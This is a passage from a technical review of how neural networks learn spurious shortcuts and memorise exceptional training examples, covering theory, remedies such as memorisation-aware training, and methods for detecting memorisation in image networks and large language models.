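
x = (core feature, γ × cue feature, ε)

The core feature varies around y, and the cue feature around a. The last part, ε, is a list of d random numbers with standard deviation σ, which differ from one example to the next and have no relation to the label. They represent details, such as the exact pattern of leaves in a photograph, that would let a network recognise a particular example. The factor γ makes the cue larger than the core feature, so the model learns the cue faster.

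Bayat and colleagues first trained a model with ρ = 0.9 and γ = 5. Without the random details, it learned the cue first and soon classified nearly all the examples that followed it. The exceptions then caused most of the remaining loss. The model could not recognise them individually, so it shifted to the core feature and became accurate on both groups. With the random details, it fitted the exceptions individually, kept relying on the cue and failed on new exceptions.

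A calculation with 1,000 training examples shows why. With weak regularisation, a linear model tends towards the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its label. Using only the core feature takes a weight of 1, so the sum is 1. The cue has a value of 5 or −5, so the 900 examples that follow it need a weight of only 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the sum. That weight gives each of the 100 exceptions a score of −1, and the model has to use the random details to raise each score by 2. If there are 20,000 details with a variance of 0.1, this adds about 4/2,000 to the sum for each exception, or 0.2 in total. Using the shortcut and memorising the 100 exceptions therefore gives a sum of about 0.24, compared with 1 for the core feature. The solution with the smallest sum combines both approaches, but it still gives new exceptions an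 average score of about −0.4 and misclassifies almost all of them.

The theorem in the paper covers a linear model with very weak regularisation and a very large number of training examples, n. Training accuracy approaches 100% whether or not the inputs contain random details, but the prediction ŷ for a new example differs:

without random details (σ → 0): Pr[ŷ = y] → 1

with enough random details: Pr[ŷ = a] → 1

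The model predicts the true label without them, but with them it predicts the cue, so it gets every new exception wrong and scores 50% on test data in which the cue is random. "Enough" means that σ does not shrink towards zero, d is much larger than log n, and γ is much larger than σ√(d/m), where m = ρn is the number of training examples that follow the cue. The theorem only requires ρ to be above 0.501.

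The condition on d seems too weak, and the result probably needs d to be at least roughly as large as the number of exceptions. With a million examples and ρ = 0.9, there are 100,000 exceptions, while log n is about 14. If d is 1,400, a hundred times log n, a linear model can use the random details to fit only about 2,800 unrelated labels. It could not memorise the exceptions, so it could reach 100% training accuracy only by using the core feature. One step of the proof also has λ, the regularisation strength, where an earlier bound in the paper implies 1/λ.

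The assumptions leave out much of what happens in a real network. The proof treats the core feature and the cue as exact, although a real bird may be partly hidden. A linear model can only assign weights to the features it receives, while a deep network builds its own and may have learned useful ones in pretraining. Exceptions in real data can also resemble one another, which would let a network learn a rule for them. The model extends to several cues, at least in simulation. When Bayat and colleagues added a second cue of the same strength, ordinary training did no better than guessing on the smallest group.

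### Why larger networks can do worse

Sagawa and colleagues had earlier found the same combination in networks trained with extra weight on the exceptions. Worst-group error rose with size in their CelebA networks. They also tested classifiers of increasing size on Waterbirds, using features from a fixed pretrained network. The best classifier, which was too small to fit all its training images, misclassified 26.6% of the worst group's test images. Those large enough to fit every training image misclassified at least 42.4%.

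Their explanation is that large networks tend towards solutions that require memorising fewer examples. In their artificial data, 3,000 examples each have 100 noisy core features and 100 much clearer cue features, and the cue matches the label 90% of the time. Averaging the core features gives the wrong label for about 16% of examples, so a model that relied on them would have to memorise around 480 examples, compared with 300 for a model that relied on the cue. On the worst group, small models had the lowest error, 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%.

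Increasing model size was no longer harmful when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the cue with noise, or when they made the groups equal in size. This supports Bayat and colleagues' claim that memorisation does most damage when it accompanies a shortcut. However, without the extra weight on exceptions, worst-group error was high at every model size, even in models too small to memorise the training set. A small model can misclassify the exceptions instead of memorising them. Memorisation can therefore remove the need to learn the real feature, but a shortcut can do harm even without memorisation.

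### Memorisation-aware training

Bayat and colleagues propose a remedy called memorisation-aware training (MAT). It starts with two networks, each trained on a random half of the data in a way that encourages shortcuts. Each network then predicts the labels of the other half. It can't have memorised those examples, so its predictions mostly show what the shortcut alone would give. A new network trains on all the data with the loss

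ℓ(softmax(f(xᵢ) + log p(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

where f(xᵢ) is its list of class scores for example i, p(xᵢ) is the list of adjusted probabilities from the earlier predictions, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If the earlier predictions give the correct one of two classes a 90% chance, that class starts with a lead of log 9, or about 2.2. If they give it 10%, as they might for an exception, it starts 2.2 behind. The new network therefore gains little by repeating the shortcut and has to work harder on the exceptions. The adjustment applies only during training.

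The table compares MAT with ordinary training. In some runs, Bayat and colleagues used group labels on the validation data to choose the training settings and the stopping point, and in the others they had no group labels.

| Dataset and group labels | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | MAT, average | MAT, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, validation only | 97.3% | 72.6% | 90.4% | 88.1% |
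| Waterbirds, none | 83.5% | 66.4% | 90.4% | 88.1% |
| CelebA, validation only | 95.6% | 47.2% | 92.4% | 90.5% |
| CelebA, none | 95.4% | 54.3% | 92.3% | 89.9% |

With group labels for validation, MAT did much better on the worst group, but its average accuracy fell by 7 points on Waterbirds and 3 on CelebA. Other methods did slightly better than MAT on the worst group of Waterbirds, such as the reweighting method AFR, which reached 90.4%.

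Bayat and colleagues also estimated Feldman's memorisation score for the Waterbirds images. After ordinary training, the exceptions had higher scores than the other images. After MAT, the scores were lower overall and similar across groups. These results fit their explanation but don't prove that reducing memorisation caused the improvement, because MAT also gives the exceptions more weight.

Memorisation can be harmless. In a separate experiment, Bayat and colleagues trained models to predict a number from one real feature, using slightly wrong target values. When the inputs also contained faint random details, the model learned the true curve and used the details to fit the errors, so its predictions for new inputs stayed accurate. When the details were ten times stronger, the model relied on them too much and learned the curve only partly. Without them, it had to bend the curve to pass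 through every wrong value. A sign of memorisation therefore doesn't by itself show that the memorisation is harmful.

### Are the exceptions stored in a few channels?

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for memorised exceptions in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. The researchers zeroed up to three channels (the outputs of single filters), choosing those with the largest weights or gradients. A channel's gradient shows how strongly the loss depends on its weights. Zeroing the channels changed accuracy on training images by up to 11.96 percentage points in the minority groups, but by at most 2.15 points in the majority groups. The researchers concluded that the network memorises exceptions in a few critical channels.

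The network's accuracy before they changed it suggests a more modest conclusion:

| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.34% | 96.98% | 0.36 |
| Landbirds on water | 47.83% | 35.68% | 12.15 |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.64% | 56.98% | 12.66 |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.63% | 96.26% | 1.37 |

The network misclassified more than half of the landbirds on water in its training set, so it can't have memorised most of them. If the training and test images in a group are equally difficult, the difference in the last column is a rough estimate of the group's average memorisation score by Feldman's definition. This estimate is about 0.12 for the exceptions, clearly higher than for the other images but far from 1. You and colleagues selected the version of the network with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, so training may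 have stopped before the network memorised more.

A group's accuracy can also change for reasons unrelated to memorisation. When a network classifies about half of a group correctly, many of that group's images probably lie close to the class boundary, so any disturbance will change some of the answers. Few images are likely to be that close in a group with 97% accuracy. Changing other channels by the same amount would help to rule out this explanation.

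The comparison with test images is better evidence of memorisation. Zeroing the three channels with the largest weights changed accuracy on waterbirds on land by 10.72 points in the training set but only 0.31 points in the test set. If this had disrupted the network generally, accuracy should have changed in both sets. For landbirds on water, however, the same procedure changed test accuracy slightly more than training accuracy (2.17 points versus 1.63).

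The groups are also small. Waterbirds has 56 training images of waterbirds on land, so a change of 10.72 points is six images. The 11.96 points for landbirds on water is 22 images out of 184. The effect did not grow steadily with the number of channels zeroed. Zeroing one, two, three, five and ten channels changed accuracy on landbirds on water by 4.90, 3.07, 1.63, 20.72 and 20.01 points. On CelebA, zeroing one channel changed accuracy by 10.24 points for blond men, the smallest group, but also by 4.85 points for a larger group.

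You and colleagues then tried to counteract the critical channels by further training the network so that its internal representation of an image matched that of a copy without those channels. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 64.0% to 80.9% after 20 extra passes through the data, but stopping after ten lowered it to 55.0%. The method also puts more emphasis on images that the two networks treat differently, so it doesn't isolate the effect of memorisation any better than MAT does.

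*FairDropout* (Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2025) studied a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA. For each of 100 images of blond men and 100 images from other groups, they removed channels one at a time until the network changed its answer, choosing channels that had little effect on other images. The network's answer changed after fewer removals for the blond men. This could again mean that the network stored those images in a few channels, or only that they were closer to the decision boundary. But removing the channels linked to a blond man in the training set raised test accuracy on the worst-performing group about 75% of the time, which closeness to the boundary alone doesn't explain.

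Their remedy, FairDropout, confines memorised details to particular neurons. All examples share some of the neurons in a layer, and each training example can use only its assigned portion of the rest. The network drops these assigned neurons when it classifies new inputs. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was about 45% with the assigned neurons and about 80% without them. Nothing else in the network changed, so this is good evidence that those neurons reduced worst-group accuracy. It doesn't show that an ordinary network separates memorised details so neatly, because FairDropout forces this separation. In a benchmark without group labels, FairDropout raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 77.8% on Waterbirds and from 69.1% to 75.6% on CelebA.

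### How the two faults can hide each other

A network with both faults could have normal average entropy and mutual information (MI), because a shortcut should lower entropy and raise MI, while memorised examples should do the opposite. Suppose 300 of a layer's 900 neurons mostly carry the shortcut cue and have an average entropy of 2.4 bits, while the other 600 respond to details of individual examples and average 3.3 bits. The layer's average is then 3.0 bits, the same as in a healthy network where every neuron has an entropy of 3.0 bits.

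High and low MI values can cancel out in the average in the same way. If each pair of cue neurons shares 0.9 nats and all other pairs share nothing, the average is about 0.1 nats, because one pair in nine consists of two cue neurons. A healthy network whose pairs all share 0.1 nats would have the same average. A plot of MI across all pairs would tell the two networks apart, because the faulty one would have a small separate peak at 0.9 nats. Testers should therefore look at the distributions of both measures, not only the averages.

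This masking effect is an inference, because Bansal and colleagues induced the two faults in separate experiments. Their results on coloured digits give some reason to doubt that the effects cancel completely. At α = 0.75, the training set probably contained thousands of exceptions, but average entropy was still lower than without the shortcut. It isn't known whether those networks memorised the exceptions or learned the digits' shapes. If a network stores its exceptions in only a few channels, as You and colleagues suggest, its averages will mostly reflect the shortcut. Masking is more likely when there are many exceptions.

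Comparing training inputs with held-out inputs might reveal the memorisation. A shortcut is a general rule, so it should produce similar activations for both, while a memorised exception should produce different ones. For example, the network gives the right label to a waterbird on land from the training set, but the wrong one to a similar new photograph. A tester could measure entropy and MI on equal numbers of training and held-out exceptions, then check whether the gap between the two sets is larger than in healthy reference networks. The sign of the gap is hard to predict. Neurons that respond to single training images would lower entropy on held-out inputs, but grouping images by their stored labels would lower it on training inputs. Averages over the whole dataset would hardly change, because only about 5% of the Waterbirds training images are exceptions.

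Another option is to compare entropy within each group with entropy over all inputs. For a neuron with activation A and group labels G, the difference is

H(A) − H(A | G) = I(A; G)

where H(A | G) is the average entropy within the groups, weighted by their size. A neuron that only copies the background might have an entropy of 1 bit over all the photographs, but it has none within a group whose photographs share the same background. A neuron that responds to details of individual photographs should keep most of its entropy within each group. The tester should use equal numbers of photographs from each group, since 56 photographs can't give an entropy above log₂ 56, or 5.8 bits, however many bins there are. This comparison is also an untested inference, and it requires someone to have identified the cue and labelled the groups.

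### Sorting single examples

When there are no group labels, a tester can try to sort individual training examples into minority, rare and mislabelled ones, because each kind needs different treatment.

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, use the network's activations for this. At every layer, they classify an input by a vote among the 30 training examples with the most similar activations. The input's prediction depth is the earliest layer from which all the votes agree with the network's final answer. They trained 250 networks on random 90% portions of CIFAR-10, so each image had an average depth for when it was in the training set and another for when it was held out. The combinations suggest four types of example:

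| Depth when held out | Depth in training | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy, usually a typical member of its class |
| Low | High | Looks like another class, including mislabelled images |
| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given |
| High | High | Ambiguous, including corrupted images and rare subtypes |

Prediction depth can confuse minority examples with mislabelled ones. A network that relies on backgrounds would quickly classify a new waterbird on land as a landbird, but would have difficulty grouping it with other waterbirds during training. This puts the waterbird in the same row as a mislabelled landbird. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, this row included correctly labelled birds flying against a blue sky, which the networks confused with aeroplanes. The last row also combines rare examples, which are often worth keeping, with corrupted ones.

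The results of Baldock and colleagues also show that a network's final answer may not reflect what its earlier layers have learned. For the 100 images that best fitted the third type, the vote at an intermediate layer was 98% accurate, while the full network was 25% accurate.

*Beyond Distribution Shift* uses prediction depth to look for shortcuts in a whole dataset. Its main idea is that a cue is harmful only if it is easier for the network to learn than the real feature. In one test, each input paired a cue image with an image of the object to be classified. When the object was an item of clothing and the cue was a handwritten digit, which is easier to recognise, accuracy fell to about 51% once the cue image was blank. When the cue was a colour photograph, which is harder to recognise, accuracy stayed at about 99%.

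An easy cue lets the network settle many answers in its first few layers, so a plot of prediction depths peaks early. Adding a white patch to images of handwritten Japanese characters, in a position that revealed the class, reduced the average depth from about 5 layers to 1. A network trained to detect a collapsed lung in real chest X-rays also had early peaks after just one pass through the data. Image maps showed that its first layers focused on chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. The network's AUC, the chance that it scores a random patient with the condition above one without it, was 0.94 for patients with a drain but 0.74 for those without.

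An early peak doesn't show whether a network has learned a shortcut or a real feature that is easy to learn. Ordinary handwritten digits have an average depth of only 2.2 layers. The peak is suspicious mainly when the task is known to be hard. Detecting a collapsed lung, for example, is hard even for radiologists. In the X-ray network, a separate late peak grew as training continued. Memorised exceptions would probably appear in a late peak too, but so would examples that the network classifies using a difficult real feature.

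*Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) measures forgetting instead. It trains a network on one part of the data, continues training on another part, and records when the network starts to misclassify examples from the first. Networks tend to forget mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones more slowly. This helps because complex, noisy and mislabelled examples may all take a long time to learn, so learning speed alone doesn't separate them. But minority examples might look mislabelled by this measure too. If most of the second part follows the shortcut, further training will reinforce the shortcut and could quickly erase what the network had stored about the exceptions.

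Fazla and Hashemi deal with this problem by giving each example two difficulty scores, one for the cue and one for the real feature. They train one network to rely on the shortcut by repeatedly giving more weight to the examples that are already easy for it. They then train a second network with the first one's log-probabilities added to its logits, much as in MAT, so it has to learn what the shortcut doesn't explain. An example's cue score is its average loss in the first network, and its real-feature score is its average loss in the second. For the 100 Waterbirds images with the highest real-feature scores, these scores closely matched those from a network trained on the birds without backgrounds, with a cosine similarity of 0.918 (1 would mean they were proportional).

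Fazla and Hashemi used the scores to choose 10% of the training images, including many with difficult cues. An ordinary network trained on this selection reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 81.2% for one trained on all the images with balanced classes. On coloured digits whose cue matched the label 99.5% of the time, the figures were 83.4% and 56.6%.

Mislabelled examples could still enter the selection, because a landbird on land that is labelled as a waterbird also contradicts the shortcut. The real-feature score might help separate these from real exceptions, because a clear waterbird should be easy for the second network to classify correctly, while a mislabelled landbird should be hard to fit to its label. An unusual waterbird would also be hard, so rare and mislabelled examples might not be separated.

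A tester can check the doubtful cases by changing the cue, as in a counterfactual test. If the tester takes a held-out photograph of a waterbird on land and moves the bird to water, a network that relies on backgrounds should predict the given label. It would also do so for a landbird mislabelled as a waterbird, however, so the tester still has to look at the bird.

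## Applying the method to large language models

The largest network that Bansal and colleagues measured, RoBERTa-base, has about 123 million parameters and sorts biographies by occupation. Large language models have billions of parameters and generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Choosing each token is in effect a classification with tens of thousands of possible answers, so a text has no single label.

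Shortcut learning and memorisation are both harder to define for a large language model. The model can memorise whole passages rather than labels, and its users want it to memorise facts. For example, it has memorised that Paris is the capital of France, but it can use that fact to answer questions that were not in its training data. It also uses many rules at once, so a tester has to check for shortcuts on a particular task rather than in general.

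The measurements are also harder to make. A layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs, so a tester would have to sample the pairs. Few testers could afford to train a set of large reference models. No one appears to have published neuron entropies and pairwise mutual information (MI) for a large language model, so predictions have to rest on other kinds of studies of these models.

### Wrong answers stored alongside a working rule

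*Reason to Rote* studies how language models store wrong answers without losing the ability to work out right ones. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, from scratch on two tasks and made 5% of the training answers wrong.

| | Addition | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Example | 3012+2473= | Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam? |
| Layers in the network | 4 | 8 |
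| Training questions | 40,000 | 6,400, plus 4,000 sentences stating the facts |
| Wrong answers | 2,000 | 320 |
| Validation questions | 10,000 | 1,600 |

In the wrong sums, every digit differed from the correct one, so the network couldn't produce them by adding.

Even on the mislabelled problems, the network first learned to give the correct sums, although its training data contained only wrong answers to them. It answered nearly all of these problems correctly by step 4,000 of 12,000. After step 5,000, it began to give the wrong answers from its training data instead. By the end, it had memorised nearly all of these wrong answers but still added new numbers almost perfectly. The two-step network learned in the same order, although it never answered all the mislabelled problems correctly.

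The correct answers remained readable inside the trained addition network. The researchers applied its final output step to the activations of earlier layers, which shows what answer the network would give if it stopped there, and checked only the first digit of the sum. On the memorised problems, the third of the four layers gave the correct digit about 50% of the time and the stored wrong digit about 10% of the time. In the last layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%. A larger network with the design of Qwen2.5-0.5B, also trained from scratch, showed the same shift from the correct digit to the stored one.

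The researchers then identified the connections that mattered most for each kind of answer. Those behind correct answers overlapped heavily with those behind memorised ones, and were often a subset of them. The two-step questions provided a more direct test. Answering the example requires identifying Adam's mentor, but a network that had memorised the final answer could skip that step. Yet removing information about the mentor from the activations also made memorised wrong answers substantially less likely, although it harmed correct answers on new questions more.

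Single neurons in the addition network show how it could store an error without losing the rule. The training data gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. The neuron with the most influence on this stored answer normally responded to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. After the network memorised the error, the neuron's activation for this problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18, but its overall pattern stayed much the same. The researchers call such exceptions "outlier heuristics".

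To test whether the exceptions held the stored errors, the researchers ran the same problems through a copy of the network saved at step 1,000. They then replaced the finished network's neuron activations with that copy's, one layer at a time, without changing any weights. Doing this in the higher layers sharply weakened the stored errors and returned accuracy on validation problems to 100%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it comes from a four-layer network, and the method requires a copy saved before the network memorised anything.

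### Would diversity change?

If memorising an error only adds an exception to a neuron's existing pattern, the neuron's entropy may barely change. Suppose the tester uses 100 bins, and the neuron moves to a different bin for a share ε of the inputs while its range stays the same. Its entropy can then change by at most

ε log₂ 99 + ε log₂(1/ε) + (1 − ε) log₂(1/(1 − ε)) bits

A neuron that makes an exception for one problem in 1,000 could change by no more than about 0.02 bits. If it made an exception for every wrong answer, or 5% of the problems, the limit would be about 0.6 bits. The change might be even smaller on held-out problems, because they don't include the memorised ones.

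This is an inference, and one result counts against it. The researchers mapped the neurons' patterns using 200,000 random additions that were not in the training set, and the patterns looked noticeably noisier after memorisation. Memorising the exceptions therefore seems to affect how the network processes other problems, which could raise entropy on held-out inputs, though nobody has measured by how much. DistilBERT's entropy, at least, hardly changed when Bansal and colleagues shuffled a small share of its labels.

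A tester who has an earlier copy of a model would probably learn more by comparing each neuron's activation on the same input before and after training than by comparing entropies. Entropy doesn't depend on which input produced which activation, so two neurons could change in opposite ways on thousands of inputs and each keep the same entropy.

### Many heuristics at once

Larger models also do arithmetic with neurons that respond to particular numerical ranges and patterns. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave short problems such as "226 − 68 =" to four language models with 6 billion to 70 billion parameters. They then replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its activation for a different problem, and rated the neuron as more important the more this changed the answer.

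In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce the correct answers to arithmetic problems. Many followed a recognisable rule. For example, one responded when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to features such as an even first number. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule.

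Each rule only slightly raises the scores of some numbers, but together the rules usually give the correct answer the highest total. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and fell less on other problems. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a list of memorised sums.

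Knowing that a result lies between 150 and 180 is valid evidence about the answer for any two numbers, so these heuristics are not shortcuts in the sense of heuristic memorisation. An example of such a shortcut is identifying an animal as a cow from a grassy background, which isn't valid evidence.

A large set of different heuristics also probably wouldn't produce the measurements that Bansal and colleagues associate with a shortcut. Suppose one neuron switches on when the first number is even, and another when the result falls in a range that covers 3% of the problems. The first has an entropy of 1 bit and the second about 0.2 bits, but their MI is close to zero. A layer of such neurons could have both low entropy and low MI, a combination that has no established interpretation. MI would be high only if many neurons followed the same rule or closely related ones.

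An average over a whole layer could hide the effect. If 1.5% of the neurons each lost 1 bit of entropy, the layer's average would fall by only 0.015 bits. Ordinary text also contains little arithmetic, so a tester should use prompts from the task in question. The tester should record activations at the last token before the answer, because Nikankin and colleagues found these neurons active there.

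### Counting memorised bits

A model's output probabilities offer another way to measure memorisation. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, count how many bits a model saves when it encodes a text, compared with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language:

memorised bits = log₂ max(p_model, p_ref) − log₂ p_ref

Here p_model and p_ref are the probabilities that the tested model and the reference model assign to the text. If a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 bits with the tested model, the tested model has memorised 50 bits of it.

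Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorise by training small models on random sequences, which contain nothing general to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, or 704 bits of information. As the training set grew, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at around 3.6 bits per parameter. Estimates for individual models at the usual numerical precision ranged from about 2.9 to 3.9. Doubling the precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits in the weights did not store training data.

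The estimated number of bits stored per parameter depends on the experiment. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits from artificial facts, and the random-label tests in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.78 bits.

With real text, the models memorised individual passages until the training set exceeded their capacity. As the training set grew further, they stored less about each passage and became better at predicting new text. Once the training set was large enough and free of duplicates, they completed passages from it word for word about as often as passages outside it, so completing a passage word for word doesn't prove that a model memorised it.

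A large model's capacity also limits how much of its training data it can store. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues cite one such model trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its capacity would be about 0.002 bits per training token. The model could still store some passages in full, but they would be a tiny fraction of its training data and would probably have little effect on average entropy.

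Counting bits doesn't separate shortcut learning from memorisation. If the model under test and the reference model have learned the same shortcut, they give similar probabilities and the shortcut adds nothing to the count. If only the model under test has learned it, the shortcut can count as memorisation.

Work using the same measure suggests that testers could make reference models with less computation by training adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original model unchanged. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that adapters on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, stored at least 2 bits of random text per parameter. A tester could train one adapter on shuffled labels and another on data with a planted cue, then compare both with a fine-tuned model, though nobody appears to have tried this.

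### Separating recitation from reasoning

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used activations to decide which parts of a model's weights to remove. Changing the weights slightly in certain directions sharply raises the loss on a memorised example, but these directions differ between examples. The loss averaged over many texts therefore curves little in these directions and more in directions that many texts share.

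They ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. For each table of weights W, they recorded the activations going in and the gradients coming back, and found the main directions in which each varied. This let them split W into components and estimate the curvature of each:

W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, with curvature λᵢμⱼ

where uᵢ is a gradient direction, vⱼ is an activation direction, and λᵢ and μⱼ measure how strongly the gradients and activations vary along them. Cᵢⱼ is the size of the component. In three of the later layers, they kept the most curved components, which accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and removed the rest.

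Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages exactly. Afterwards it completed 3.4%. On historical quotations, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%, whereas an earlier method that learns what to remove from known memorised passages left it at 60%. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, but its effect on other abilities varied widely:

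| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The drop in arithmetic performance doesn't prove that the model had memorised sums. In one word problem, the edited model set out the same steps as the original model but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised such calculations or may need narrowly used directions to carry them out precisely. The second explanation would fit the specialised neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found.

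An image network trained with 10% of its labels wrong provided a clearer test, because the researchers knew what it had memorised. A similar edit reduced the share of mislabelled training images that the network gave the wrong label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share it gave the true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Validation accuracy rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Like the addition network, the image network had retained information about the correct answers despite memorising wrong ones.

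The method doesn't need labels to rank the components, but the researchers used known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit. The edit probably wouldn't remove a common shortcut. Many texts would share it, so its components would tend to have high curvature and the edit would keep them.

### What counts as a neuron

Each layer of a transformer contains a small network called an MLP, whose hidden units are neurons in the ordinary sense. The layer adds the MLP's output to the residual stream, a list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. DistilBERT and RoBERTa-base have 768 numbers in the residual stream but 3,072 MLP neurons per layer, so testers have to state which of the two they measured.

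The numbers in the residual stream are a less natural unit than MLP neurons. In many designs, rotating the stream's axes and adjusting the weights to match changes the entropies and MI but not the outputs. Suppose two independent numbers follow bell curves, one three times as wide as the other. Their MI is zero, but after a 45-degree rotation it is 0.51 nats. MLP neurons don't have this problem, because the non-linear function acts on each one separately.

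*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) gives another reason to prefer MLP neurons. Superposition means representing more features than there are numbers to represent them, by letting the features overlap. Linsefors expects something like this in the residual stream of a well-trained model, but not in its MLP neurons.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata disputes many researchers' conclusion that MLP neurons are hard to interpret because a single one can respond to several unrelated things. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% have one main job in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must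 be to be ignored.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. One neuron added the name "John" both in answers about who wrote one of the Gospels and in answers about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, so it had the same effect on unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

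If these findings hold, a tester can more easily find out why a neuron's entropy is high or low by looking at what the neuron does. The findings don't make high entropy a sign of memorised examples, since a neuron with one function can still respond with widely varying strength. They also don't guarantee that memorisation leaves a visible mark. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, much as the addition network reused its existing patterns.

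Entropy may also give too much weight to activations that have little effect. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its highest 3% and lowest 3% of activations. The other 94% would largely determine its entropy. Limiting the bins to the 1st to 99th percentiles, which protects against outliers, would also hide differences among the strongest activations. For language models, testers should probably report entropy separately for strong activations.

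The share of activations that matter varies between models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons for each token and the largest 21.5%, but the largest needed about 20 times as many neurons in total. A fixed cut-off for strong activations would therefore not be comparable across models.

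### Detection and localisation

Even if neurons are meaningful units, the ones that best predict a behaviour may not cause it. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim that a few neurons detect and help control hallucination, in which a model makes false or unsupported statements. Hallucination differs from memorisation, but the same problem applies to any behaviour that testers try to trace to particular neurons.

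Researchers asked Gemma 3 4B each question ten times and kept only the questions it always or never answered correctly. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart using the activity of 348,160 neurons. A penalty during training kept the number of neurons it used as low as possible, and it ended up using 4 to 10, depending on the dataset. On held-out questions, it scored a random hallucinated answer as more likely to be hallucinated than a random correct one 81% of the time for general trivia, 97% for biomedicine and 63% for web questions.

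The neurons therefore predicted hallucination, but other neurons could too. Cavus and colleagues checked 22 of the chosen neurons and found that 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had not chosen. This kind of classifier tends to pick more or less arbitrarily among correlated neurons. When the researchers repeated the selection on resampled data, two selections shared on average only 45–69% of their combined neurons. When they used a penalty that spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original choices still ranked among the most important.

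Switching off the chosen neurons lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, a statistically significant drop. But switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may not have been specific to the chosen ones. Cavus and colleagues didn't check whether the change harmed the model's general abilities.

Diversity measurements carry the same risk. The neurons in a group with high MI may all encode a shortcut, but the model might use only some of them, or rely on another part of the network that drives them all. Since redundant neurons can make up for one another's loss, a tester should switch off the whole group and compare the effect with that of switching off another group of the same size whose neurons are equally correlated. Cavus and colleagues propose a similar control, using neurons that correlate strongly with the chosen ones, but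 have not yet run it.
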